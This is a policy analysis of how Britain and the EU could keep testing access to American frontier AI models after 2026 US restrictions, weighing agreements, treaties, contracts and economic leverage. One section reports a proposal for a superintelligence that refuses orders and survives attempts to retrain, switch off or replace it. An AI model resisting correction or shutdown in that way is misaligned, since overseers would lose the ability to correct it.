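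An agreement that Congress has authorised in advance is more solid, and police work offers a useful model. American law generally forbids US companies to give foreign governments the content of their users' messages. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, the executive can lift that ban for a country whose legal safeguards it approves. Since October 2022, such an agreement has let British investigators demand data directly from American companies. Either government can end it by written notice, and the US attorney general must reapprove Britain every five years.

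Congress could pass an act like the CLOUD Act for model testing, so that approved foreign testers would not need an export licence. That would remove the obstacle that Lutnick's letter created in June 2026, but it would not oblige a developer to submit a model. The CLOUD Act only allows American companies to answer British orders, and any duty to answer comes from British law. An American act on testing would likewise need a British law or a contract to create a duty to submit models.

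### Treaties

The US Constitution requires the Senate's consent to make a treaty but doesn't say who may end one. In 1978 President Jimmy Carter gave a year's notice to end the defence treaty with Taiwan, and Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) the Supreme Court, without hearing argument, ordered the lower court to dismiss the case. Four justices thought the dispute was a political question that judges should not decide. A fifth, Lewis Powell, thought the suit came too early because Congress as a body had not opposed the president. No view had a majority, but presidents have ended treaties alone ever since.

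International law is stricter. Under Article 54 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may leave a treaty in the way the treaty provides or with the consent of all the parties. Under Article 56, a state may not leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and it must then give at least twelve months' notice. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, though the State Department accepts much of it as customary law.

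A host state might also argue that AI has changed so much since it signed the treaty that it may withdraw. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows that plea only if the original circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent, the change was unforeseen, and it radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. Hungary made this plea before the International Court of Justice in 1997 to justify ending a treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams, citing, among other things, advances in environmental knowledge. The court rejected it and said that such advances had not been completely unforeseen. The plea would be even harder to make against a treaty written to protect access as models grow more powerful, because the text would show that the parties expected that change.

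Cooperation can stop well before a notice period ends, as it did when the United States left the World Health Organization (WHO). Congress had approved membership in 1948 on condition that the country could leave with a year's notice after paying its dues for the year. Trump ordered the withdrawal on 20 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. But within a week of the order, the main American public health agency had told its staff to stop working with the WHO. The United States also left with about $260 million in unpaid dues. If Washington gave notice on a testing treaty the same way, the ally might lose its tests within days, even though its legal right to them would last a year.

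Washington would probably also insist on a security exception. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the basic treaty on trade in goods, lets a state take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. American governments have long argued that this wording leaves the judgement to each state. In December 2022 World Trade Organization panels rejected that argument in cases that four countries, including NATO members Norway and Turkey, had brought against American steel and aluminium tariffs. The United States kept the tariffs and said it would not let the panels decide its security.

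A testing treaty with an exception that broad would permit the June directive. Negotiators could try for a narrower exception that lets the host state postpone a test for, say, 30 days while it repairs its own systems, but not refuse it. That would address the reason American officials gave for the September request, but not an intelligence agency's wish for lasting secrecy.

An ally could not count on American courts to enforce a treaty. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that American courts cannot enforce some treaty obligations until Congress passes a law to carry them out, even after the International Court of Justice has ruled against the United States. Congress can also override a treaty within American law with a later statute.

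### American statutes

A statute is harder to end than anything a president signs alone, because both houses must vote to repeal it and the president must sign the repeal, unless two-thirds of each house override a veto. But Congress usually lets the president set aside a foreign policy law on national security grounds. In 1995 it passed a law requiring the American embassy in Israel to move to Jerusalem by May 1999. The president could suspend the financial penalty for missing the deadline for six months at a time to protect national security interests, and presidents of both parties did so for 18 years.

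A better precedent for foreign testers comes from AUKUS, the defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States. In December 2023 Congress told the State Department to exempt Britain and Australia from most arms export licences once their own controls were comparable to American ones. In April 2024 the department found that neither country qualified yet, but the exemption took effect that September, after both had tightened their laws. The allies knew what conditions they had to meet and could meet them, which was impossible for a European agency hoping to use Mythos in June 2026. But the department excluded a list of technologies from the exemption, including some of the most sensitive. A similar law for AI could exclude the models that foreign overseers most need to test.

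Courts would probably accept a president's claim that national security required a waiver, but Congress could make that less automatic. In *Egan*, a case about security clearances, the Supreme Court said courts were reluctant to intrude on national security decisions "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". A statute could require written reasons for a waiver, limit it to 60 days, and restore ordinary judicial review, from which Congress has exempted export controls. It could also give a named foreign institute the right to sue, which UK AISI now lacks.

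Congress can try to protect a treaty in the same way. In 2023 it barred the president from leaving NATO without a two-thirds vote in the Senate or an act of Congress. Nobody has tested that law, but an earlier attempt to protect the Open Skies Treaty failed. That treaty let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory, and was one of the few to give foreign overseers a direct view of American military sites. Congress required the government to warn it 120 days before giving notice of leaving. In May 2020 the Trump administration gave notice without that warning, and its lawyers later called the requirement unconstitutional. The United States left the treaty six months after giving notice.

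### Contracts with a developer

A government could instead buy a right to test each new model. *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models* (2026), by the London law firm Bristows, explains why ordinary AI contracts would not secure that right. Citing a review of suppliers' standard terms by researchers at Queen Mary University of London, the firm reports that many providers can end a contract whenever they like and suspend service where the law requires it, and some can change the list of countries they serve. Suppliers often treat a government order as force majeure, an event outside their control that excuses them from meeting their obligations, while the customer usually still has to pay.

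A government could negotiate better terms than these. Bristows suggests that large customers ask for proper notice, a duty to try to overcome the disruption, and a quick return of service when the law allows. The contract could also make the supplier responsible for obtaining export permits. Under that clause, Anthropic would have had to apply for a licence for UK AISI in June instead of waiting for Washington to lift the ban.

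A contract cannot oblige a developer to break the criminal law of its own country, however it is worded, and a British court might not enforce it. Under a rule from a 1920 English case, courts will not enforce a duty that has become illegal in the place where the parties agreed to perform it. The shipowner in that case could not recover freight payable in Spain above a limit that Spain had imposed after the contract was signed. If the model runs on American servers, American law decides what is illegal. The rule might not apply if the developer had promised to run the model on British soil, but its managers would still face prosecution at home.

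Microsoft published its European Digital Commitments in April 2025, soon after Trump announced sweeping tariffs. As RUSI notes, it pledged to go to court if any government ordered it to "suspend or cease cloud operations in Europe". It also offered to write the pledge into contracts with European governments and to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use.

Microsoft has promised to sue, but it would probably have to obey the order while the case went on. The June controls on Anthropic's models ended before any judge ruled on them. The pledge also concerns a shutdown of European operations, which is much larger than the loss of one user. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it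 had not stopped serving the court itself. A foreign testing agency could likewise be cut off by name without any disruption to other European users.

Microsoft's backup code in Switzerland may be more useful than its pledge to litigate, because partners could use the code to keep services running without Microsoft. No frontier developer is known to have offered the equivalent, which would be a copy of its model weights in a friendly country. A pledge to litigate would still help foreign testers if developers adopted it, because a developer can bring a case in an American court that UK AISI cannot.

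### Laws that make market entry conditional

The EU AI Act doesn't depend on American consent. Only EU legislators can change it, but they can do so fairly quickly. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus amendments in November 2025, and they were in force by July 2026.

A developer can avoid the Act more easily than change it. The rules on general-purpose models apply to a company that places a model on the EU market, for payment or free of charge. They do not cover a model that no European customer can get, however dangerous it is, so they did not cover Mythos 5.1 when only American organisations had it. The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A developer can use its best model entirely in-house, for example to write code or design the next model, without any obligations to the AI Office, as long as it does not use the model to provide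 products or services to others and the use does not affect the rights of people in the EU.

AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes are exempt too, whoever makes them. Because the use must be exclusive, a model the public can buy, such as Fable 5, stays within the Act even if American spies also use it. A separate version that the developer trains for the Pentagon is exempt. If American developers put their most capable work into such versions, or kept it in-house, the EU's legal powers would cover only their less capable models.

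Washington might forbid a developer to give the AI Office the access it demands to a model on the European market. A similar conflict arose in 1982, when Ronald Reagan banned companies in Europe from supplying equipment made with American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain ordered four firms to ignore the ban under its Protection of Trading Interests Act, which lets ministers forbid companies to obey foreign trade controls. France and other allies also resisted. Washington penalised some of the firms, then dropped the ban within five months. European governments could keep the goods moving because the factories were in Europe. An AI model on American servers, by contrast, stops when its developer switches it off, and the AI Office could then only fine the developer or shut it out of the market.

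### The 2026 restrictions as a test

The table shows how each instrument would have applied to the June export-control letter and the September request if Britain or the EU had held one on reasonably favourable terms. "Condemned" means that the United States would have been in breach but could still have gone ahead.

| Instrument | How it ends | June letter | September request |
|---|---|---|---|
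| Memorandum | Notice, or neglect | No effect | No effect |
| Executive agreement | Notice by the president | Condemned; prevented for approved testers if Congress had authorised an exemption | Condemned |
| Treaty | Notice by the president, often six or twelve months | Condemned, unless a security exception applied | Condemned, unless a security exception applied |
| US statute | Repeal or waiver | Prevented for testers; only briefly delayed if the president could waive it | Harder to back with threats |
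| Contract with a developer | Expiry, termination or a government order | No effect, except perhaps a quicker return | Possibly prevented |
| EU AI Act | Amendment, or the developer stays out of the market | No effect, as the AI Office's powers began in August | No effect before launch; access to marketed models afterwards |

Washington consulted none of its Five Eyes or NATO allies before the June controls, according to the Social Cyber Institute. If an agreement had required consultation, this would have been a breach, and Britain might have had a few days to make the case for its testers.

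A contract would have worked best against the September request because the White House gave no legal order. A clause that excuses a developer "where required by law" would not excuse it for complying with a phone call. If a binding contract had required OpenAI and Anthropic to provide UK AISI with each new model, they could have told the White House that they had no choice. Officials would then have had to drop the request or make it in a formal letter, which somebody could have challenged. They might well have sent the letter, as they did in June after Anthropic refused an informal request.

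Enforcing the contract would have been slow. An emergency arbitrator under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce normally decides within 15 days of receiving the file, and this interruption lasted about 17. A court would also struggle to put a price on the knowledge British testers lose when a model is late, so such a contract would have to set its own penalty for a missed model.

A statute and a contract would complement each other, because the statute would stop Commerce from forbidding the tests and the contract would stop the developer from giving them up to please the White House. Britain had neither in 2026, though it could obtain the contract without a vote in Congress.

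### What governments and experts proposed in 2026

The nearest thing to an official offer was the talk of "trusted partners" at the G7 summit in Évian in June. According to three diplomats cited in Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026), *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*, a limited number of partners would get access to American frontier models and an exemption from the ban on foreigners. Delegates raised the idea mainly with Lutnick, around the opening dinner. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* gives the purpose as stronger cyber defences against rivals such as China. The diplomats mentioned no criteria for choosing partners, no notice period and no right to test a model before release.

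The G7 leaders ended their summit with a joint statement promising closer cooperation on AI, but the G7 has no formal powers, as B.T. notes in *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026). At a closed lunch there, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led alliance to set rules for AI. Nothing binding followed, according to Constantin's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026). The trusted partners that Lutnick approved nine days later were all American.

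Britain has since found it easier to get cooperation on using AI than on checking it. On 23 September, a day before the September request became public, Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) reported a new partnership between the British and US defence ministries on AI and autonomous systems. In October Britain renewed a partnership with Canada under which the two countries' institutes will share information on frontier risks and explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Like earlier agreements between institutes, it cannot give either side access to a developer's models.

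In the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries negotiate access guarantees between governments rather than through commercial contracts. Their reasoning is sound for June, when a government cut off access and no contract could have stopped it. But they are mainly concerned with keeping AI available to defend power grids and hospitals, and a guarantee written for that purpose might not cover testers. It also would not have obliged Anthropic to submit Mythos 5.1.

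A guarantee might also come with conditions. The Surrey paper mentions reports that Washington has considered restricting the use of Chinese open-weight models at home. If Washington asked allies to do the same in return for access, those that agreed would give up the models they could fall back on if the guarantee failed.

The public rules Hurel proposes would also need agreed terms for the different kinds of access. She calls "trusted partner" a political designation used in place of a technical one. An overseer could be a trusted partner and still receive only the finished product with its filters on. She also asks whether the 30-day American preview is the least time a cyber review needs, or just the period officials and companies could agree on.

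Hurel also argues that each developer would have more political weight to resist the White House if all of them followed the same access rules. Each now negotiates alone, and a company that officials have just labelled a supply chain risk is in a weak position to refuse them anything. However, two developers gave way to the September request, and a voluntary standard would not have removed their fear of another export-control letter.

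She concedes that standards bodies move more slowly than security policy, and suggests agreeing on basic disclosure, a common vocabulary and criteria for reviews before formal standards. These rules would not be binding, and Washington could ignore them without giving notice. They may be most useful as wording for a binding law or agreement. To exempt Britain from arms licences under AUKUS, Congress had to define comparable controls, and an exemption for AI model testers would need a similar definition.

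## What would make a cut-off costly for the host state?

A host state can leave a treaty or waive a statute with few consequences. Some researchers would therefore give it something to lose, such as access to machines it cannot make or computers in another country. This leverage needs no court and can restrain a government that never signed an agreement. But the power-shift problem still applies, because a loss that would hurt the host state now may matter little to it once it is much stronger. The host state may also remove this vulnerability before it cuts anyone off.

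### Eight kinds of leverage

Most of the proposals in the table appear in Forethought's essay on middle powers or in Patell and Guest's paper on restraint.

| Proposal | How it would work | What the host loses by cutting access | How the loss changes as AI advances | How the host could neutralise it first | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier data centres on allied soil | Developers get land, power and quick permits, and promise access in return | Computing power, if the ally seizes the site or cuts its electricity | Grows only if the site keeps its share of the total | Run older models there; build spare capacity at home | Strain on the ally's grid; subsidies for foreign companies |
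| Weights held abroad or in escrow | An ally or neutral party keeps a copy of each model | Control over the copied models | Shrinks as each copy ages | Stop delivering new models | Theft; the holder can remove safeguards |
| Chips and chip-making machines | Allies supply them while access continues | Growth in computing power | Grows until the host can make its own | Stockpile; move factories home | Trade retaliation; shortages elsewhere |
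| Shareholdings in developers | Public funds buy large stakes in return for access | Foreign capital | Shrinks once developers can pay for themselves | Limit foreign shareholders' rights | The ally profits from companies it tests |
| Heavy adoption | Allied customers spend so much that developers lobby for them | Export revenue | Grows with sales, but may become small beside gains at home | Keep selling the product while excluding testers | A cut-off hurts the ally more |
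| Allied staff inside developers | Allied citizens do work the developer needs | Skilled people | Shrinks as AI does more of the research | Require citizenship or clearance | Fear of spying |
| Ability to disable data centres | Allies can switch off or destroy the host's sites | Much of its AI capacity | Grows | Disperse, hide or defend the sites | A false alarm could start a war |
| AI built to refuse | Models will not help the host violate other states' sovereignty | The use of its own AI against them | Grows, if the refusal lasts | Retrain the model or build another | People give up some control over AI |

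Foreign adoption, staff and shareholdings mainly give a developer reasons to lobby its own government. They did little for testers when the June 2026 order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. A country can also lose a stake it already has. Chatham House calls Google's 2014 purchase of the British company DeepMind a cautionary tale about losing control of promising capabilities.

Chip supplies, data centres on allied soil and copies of the weights are the strongest candidates for leverage against a cut-off. Disabling data centres would do the most damage, which makes it hard to threaten over a dispute about tests.

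### Chips and chip-making machines

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korea supplies much of the fast memory that AI processors need, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the processors. If these suppliers stopped delivering, chips already in American data centres would keep working, so the damage would build up over time. A developer that had planned to double its computing power every year but got no new chips would have 71 percent of the planned amount after six months and half after a year.

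How soon a cut-off would hurt depends on what the allies withhold. Without Korean memory, chipmakers could run short within months. Without new ASML machines, they might not notice for a year or more, since it takes that long to install a machine and start selling its output. ASML could cause disruption sooner by refusing to service the machines it has already sold. But a developer that was improving its models mainly through better software could keep advancing on its existing chips, perhaps for long enough to reach the capability the allies were worried about.

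The United States can reduce this exposure. By 2025 TSMC had pledged $165 billion for sites in Arizona. ASML's most advanced machines contain light sources made in San Diego, so the United States could respond to a Dutch embargo by withholding them. Taiwan relies on American protection against China, so it would be the least willing of the three to join an embargo.

The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, argues that ASML has given the Netherlands almost no real leverage in talks on export controls, and has even attracted more American pressure. He proposes that middle powers pool what they have, including Canadian and Norwegian energy and British security expertise, so that Washington cannot press each supplier separately. A coalition could resist longer than the Netherlands alone, but an American offer to one member could break it.

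The United States, by contrast, is using diplomacy to keep supplies flowing. Its Pax Silica pact grew from seven signatories in December 2025 to 25 by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026). The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* says the pact separates allies, who help make the technology, from clients, who only buy it. In November Washington proposed widening it into an economic security pact. EU countries objected to vague definitions and feared for their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). If the wider pact bound members to keep supplying the United States, they would give up the option of cutting off supplies, and any government that wanted oversight in return would need to ask for it before signing.

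### Data centres on allied soil

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, described the basic bargain in a June 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. A country offers a developer about a gigawatt of data centres within one to two years, and in return the developer promises it the same models it sells in the American market. If Washington later restricted access, the developer and its chip supplier would have contracts and investments to protect, so they would lobby against the order.

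A country's main offer is speed in building data centres. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimated that a one-year delay costs an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, and found that delay matters more than energy prices or taxes. Yet Leicht knew of no existing deal that guaranteed access. The United Arab Emirates had struggled even to get permission to import chips, and negotiators agreed the Norwegian project before guaranteed access had become urgent. In Britain, OpenAI withdrew from its planned data centre project, citing copyright rules and energy prices.

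An ally that hosts something irreplaceable can gain from threatening to cut off access to it. In 1975 Congress stopped arms sales to Turkey over its invasion of Cyprus, and Turkey suspended operations at American bases, including posts that monitored Soviet missile tests. Congress eased the embargo within months and in 1978 agreed to end it. The listening posts were valuable because of their location, whereas a developer can usually move its computing to another country if it has spare machines there.

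The setback from a cut-off would depend on how much of the developer's computing power the ally hosts. Suppose, for example, that a developer's computing power doubles every year and a tenth of it is in Britain. Losing the British site would set the developer back by about eight weeks of growth. With three tenths in Britain, it would lose about six months. But if the site stayed the same size for two years while the total quadrupled, its share would fall from 10 to 2.5 percent and the setback to less than two weeks. Britain would have to keep adding capacity to maintain its leverage.

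Patell and Guest suggest using chips as a deposit. The host state would place many AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely for as long as it kept its word. This avoids a weakness of money in escrow, which is that the host state could wait to get the money back and then break its promise. A powerful state might take the chips back by force, but the holder could reduce that risk by destroying them at the first sign of an attack.

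Even a very large deposit may not deter a state. Russia had about $300 billion of reserves where Western governments could freeze them, and it still invaded Ukraine in 2022. Moscow may not have expected the freeze, which is a reason to state the penalty in advance. Seizing a data centre over a testing dispute, though, would be a huge step. It would also punish the developer for its government's decision and frighten other investors.

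Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, objects that supporters of the bargain would have Europe give almost anything for American models, including energy and permitting incentives for the largest cloud companies. Foreign oversight depends on what a country gets in return, since it could supply cheap power and receive only the finished product.

### Weights held abroad

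Giving an ally a copy of the weights is the simplest guarantee against a cut-off. Escrow is a weaker guarantee that developers might accept more easily. Businesses already use it for ordinary software. The supplier leaves its source code with a neutral agent, who releases it to the customer if the supplier fails. An AI developer could deposit an encrypted copy of each model on allied soil and leave the key with a third party, who would release it if the developer stopped the agreed tests.

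This is the only one of the eight proposals that would directly preserve oversight. Testers could study the copy as closely as an open-weight model, without the developer watching. But going by UK AISI's comparison on cyber tasks, the best open-weight models would match a copy deposited on the day of a cut-off within about four to seven months. The copy might stay useful for longer if the host state's agencies were still using the same model.

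The United States could stop new deposits by placing export controls on weights, the area where its legal authority is strongest. It could also insist on American consent for any use of the key, which would give it a veto over the tests and defeat the purpose.

A stolen copy of a model's weights would do lasting harm. Patell and Guest note that anyone who has the weights can cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. An ally holding a copy would therefore need security good enough to keep out foreign intelligence services, and a theft would probably end its access to anything else. A developer has little reason to accept this risk unless the ally offers something valuable, such as a large data centre.

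### Forethought's plan for middle powers

In May 2026 Forethought combined several of these levers into a two-stage plan. It assumes that American companies will probably develop superintelligence, and that middle powers should help the United States beat China in exchange for continued access. In the first stage, middle powers build economic and military leverage. In the second, they use it to ensure that superintelligence refuses to help the United States or China disempower them. Forethought thinks success at either stage could be enough.

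In the first stage, middle powers would insist on the same commercial terms as American companies, and on comparable access for their armed forces. Forethought hopes that this alone might keep them prosperous, because AI developers may capture only a small part of the gains from their technology. Others own the factories, expertise and brands that it needs, and most of those are outside the United States. To secure access, Forethought recommends that middle powers host data centres, adopt AI widely and support American foreign policy. Their governments could also invest billions or even trillions of dollars in AI developers once they go public. Forethought doesn't recommend that middle powers build frontier models.

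Forethought argues that middle powers need a credible alternative to American AI and that only China can provide one. Under its plan, they would threaten to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead of the United States, and to withdraw diplomatic and military support, if Washington refused them access that met their security needs. Forethought admits that this is far outside what politicians would now consider.

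The threat could also weaken the case for admitting foreign testers. *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (Leicht, AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that if the great powers restrict access to their best models, a middle power must be both indispensable and trustworthy to get it. That means enforcing export controls and guarding model weights. A government that talks of supplying China looks less trustworthy, and Washington would have an obvious reason to keep that government's officials away from unreleased models.

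If the United States later neared superintelligence, allies might fear that it would no longer need their chips. Forethought suggests that allies could then demand a means of destroying American data centres if their access ended. Patell and Guest describe an automatic version, such as a switch that cuts the power when it detects a violation. They compare it with the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used that procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned about a month later, though Russia and China rejected the result. A switch that protected access for testing would need a reliable way to detect violations, but an ally that can tell when it has lost an account may never learn that a new model exists.

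In the second stage, the United States would build its superintelligence to refuse orders to attack middle powers or interfere with their sovereignty. Forethought is optimistic that the United States would lose little, since it could still become extremely rich. In one variant, the system would also ensure that middle powers keep equal access to frontier AI.

Forethought has serious doubts about this stage. To be binding, the refusal would have to survive every American attempt to retrain, switch off or replace the system, or to destroy its data centres. The United States would then have permanently handed political and military power to an AI, which its citizens might well consider insane. Verifying the arrangement would be more like predicting "who would win this civil war" than checking a technical property. Forethought thinks the realistic path is to transfer control gradually, with no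 clear point at which people could no longer take it back. A time limit of, say, two years would make the commitment less drastic, but also less useful to states that expected to be weaker afterwards.

As a modest first step, Patell and Guest propose that developers write respect for sovereignty into their model specifications, the published documents that describe how their systems should behave. They think this would signal good intentions even if people could get around it. However, training doesn't always make a model follow its specification. An ally would also want to check that the models in government use had the same training as the public ones, and for that it would still need oversight access.

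### Escalation

The most serious objection to material leverage is that the United States can retaliate in areas where its allies are weaker. Guywj lists security, the global financial system and trade. In an interview summarised by Reed (2026), Leicht mentions tariffs on unrelated goods and reduced intelligence sharing, with Ukraine as an obvious place to apply pressure. In 1956 Washington blocked an International Monetary Fund loan to Britain while the pound was under attack, and Britain soon gave up its invasion of Egypt. An ally that stopped exporting chip equipment over AI access might have to choose between the embargo and its own defence.

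The Strategist's *To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most* (2026), from an Australian think tank, doubts that countries such as Australia have enough to trade. It argues that critical minerals and data centre sites are valuable but do not force a state that controls frontier models to give anything in return. It also warns that access "fails discretely", or all at once. Because a cut-off can take effect in an afternoon, leverage that takes months to hurt the host state is a poor response.

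Escalation is even harder to justify over lost oversight than over lost access to AI. Losing AI for hospitals and power companies might persuade voters to accept a trade war, but a delay in pre-release testing would not. American officials know this, so they would have had little reason to believe a threat to stop chip supplies over September's 17-day interruption. Smaller responses fit such a dispute better. Britain could, for instance, suspend the permit for a developer's next data centre and restore it the day tests resumed.

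Forethought also lists harms that could follow even if its plan worked. A world with several strong powers may be more prone to war and reckless AI races, and attacks with biological weapons may be harder to prevent there. Persuading middle powers to take superintelligence seriously might speed up its development.

### Leverage for use and leverage for oversight

Leicht told 80,000 Hours that the June ban on Fable 5 did not violate equal market access, because Americans lost the model too. By the same standard, nothing that happened to British testers in 2026 would have counted as a violation. Customers in Britain could buy Opus 5.5 when Americans could, and Mythos 5.1 was never on the general American market. Even a data centre deal that perfectly guaranteed market access would have left UK AISI shut out in September.

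Leicht treats access to restricted models as a separate problem. He thinks hosting data centres would help only a little, and that a country would mostly need to meet American standards on cybersecurity and ties to China. A testing institute is better placed to do that than a telephone company, since governments already vet the people who handle their secrets. But meeting the standards would remove one objection to access without giving Washington a reason to want foreign tests.

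Proposals for British policy often don't separate access to use AI from access to test it. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* proposes making Britain's continued access to AI beneficial to Washington and the developers, and preparing Britain to cope if that access ends. It counts safety expertise among the country's assets. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) sees leverage in British AI and chip companies such as Fractile and OLIX, some of which have public funding. A minister could use these assets to win better terms for British business and report a success without having secured any testing of the models.

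An ally can avoid this by writing oversight into the bargain over use. It could require a developer to let the national institute test each model before the model runs in a data centre in the ally's territory. The developer would have to give a few weeks' notice and some staff time, a much smaller concession than market guarantees. A developer could evade this condition by serving new models from elsewhere, so the ally would want a clause covering every model the company sells in the country. Neither clause would cover models that the host state reserved for itself.

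### A frontier model of their own

If leverage fails, allied countries could try to build their own frontier model. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (June 2026) estimated that this would cost roughly $500 billion over four years. He says his figures may be well off but should be the right order of magnitude.

| Item | Estimated cost, billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced AI chips, with data centres to house them | 275–300 |
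| Payments to consumers, industries and host regions to limit opposition | 80 |
| Staff, including compensation for the shares they give up | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies or their teams | 25 |
| Renting computing power and taking over public supercomputers | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| Foreign coding agents for the first 18 months | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

Leicht would begin with the EU, Canada and Australia, because he doubts that Britain, Japan and South Korea would risk their ties with Washington. Members would commit most of the money irrevocably. A company with strong technical leaders would run the project, and each government would appoint a senior official to deal with it. He hopes for a rudimentary model within months of the first computers coming online and a frontier model about two years after the launch.

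The project would need American chips and, at first, American coding agents, so it would depend on the country it was meant to escape. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which coalition members would withhold chip-making machines and materials if Washington blocked the chips. Nvidia, the American company that designs the chips, would then have a strong reason to lobby for the project. But the shield would use up the coalition's best leverage, leaving it little to bargain with for access to American models.

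Leicht himself concludes that the project will not happen, since finance ministries would have to borrow for a speculative venture with no clear customers. Reed reports that Leicht expects the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, which would put a start in December 2026 at around $600 billion. Brookings doubts that any coalition could match American spending, since five American companies expected to invest more than $700 billion in 2026. Leicht replies that the project could manage with less because it would not have to serve billions of users.

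Guywj accepts much of this reasoning but does not think the only options are a $500 billion project and managed dependence. He would first build the coalition to bargain for access. If that failed, its members could use the same organisation to build a model, and if the coalition broke up, they would have found this out without spending much. The United States Studies Centre, at the University of Sydney, thinks that an Australian attempt to build a frontier model would waste limited resources. It prefers to press for priority access for trusted allies, noting that Australia waited two months for Mythos Preview.

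Leicht's later "Alliance Engine" proposal would combine European industrial data and expertise with American models. Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, calls this a recipe for further capture by American companies.

An allied model would help oversight indirectly. Its testers could study a system of similar strength from the inside and learn what a given amount of computing power tends to produce. They still could not tell whether an American model had been trained to deceive or had a flaw of its own.

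### Cheaper fallbacks

A less ambitious model would cost much less. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* proposes that middle powers share an open model one or two steps behind the frontier, mainly to keep the market competitive. Leicht objects that a "fast follower" some months behind cannot replace frontier models if Washington keeps them secret, and that countries can simply buy the better models if it doesn't. He also expects followers to fall further behind once they can no longer see and imitate the best models.

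Leicht's dilemma is about using models, but an overseer gains something even from a slightly older model that nobody would choose to work with, because it shows what attackers may soon be able to do. In an earlier essay, Leicht accepts that a developer such as Mistral could be a shared European fallback in a complete cut-off, provided governments do not force their economies to use its weaker models.

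Local copies of open-weight models are cheaper still, and no foreign government can switch them off. An institute that stores each new release and has the computers to run it could keep testing even if Chinese developers stopped publishing their models. It would also need people who can retrain its copies to see how far their abilities go.

Testing capacity is the fallback most clearly suited to oversight. In April 2026 Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the country would work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Institutes that shared staff, computers and test sets could each specialise, for instance in biology or attacks on safeguards. The United States Studies Centre suggests that allied institutes could help assess jailbreaks and recommend safeguards, so that Washington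 would block a model only on evidence others could verify. Excluding the institutes would then hurt the United States slightly, because American officials would lose good advice.

### What an overseer could still learn

After a cut-off like September's, foreign testers would learn about models mainly from the released versions. They could still buy the product on launch day, with its safeguards on, though the developer could block their accounts if it recognised them. A ban on all foreign users would end this access too. Testers would then have to rely on what the developer and American researchers published about the model, and on traces left by attackers who had used it, which would reveal a capability only after someone had been harmed.

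A foreign state that lost access could still use open-weight models to roughly estimate what the best closed models can do. Suppose the length of the cyber tasks models can complete doubles every four months (an invented rate). If open models are four to seven months behind, the best closed models should manage tasks 2 to 3.4 times as long. A defence ministry could plan around that range. But UK AISI measured the gap by testing both kinds of model and could not repeat the measurement without access to the closed ones, so the estimate would grow less reliable each month.

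Incident reports could reveal failures that tests were not designed to find. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and a California law of 2025 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. These reports cover only the incidents that companies notice and recognise as reportable, and a state-run project could keep its accidents secret.

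Allies that still had access could share their results, and an American institute could probably pass on bare test scores unless the government had classified them. The recipient could not check how the tests were done.

Earlier findings would also help an overseer judge developers' claims. UK AISI has tested many models that their developers also described in public. It would need to keep a careful record, while it still had access, of where its findings differed from those descriptions. It would then know which companies tended to understate hacking ability or overstate their safeguards, and could correct for this when a company described a model the institute had never seen.
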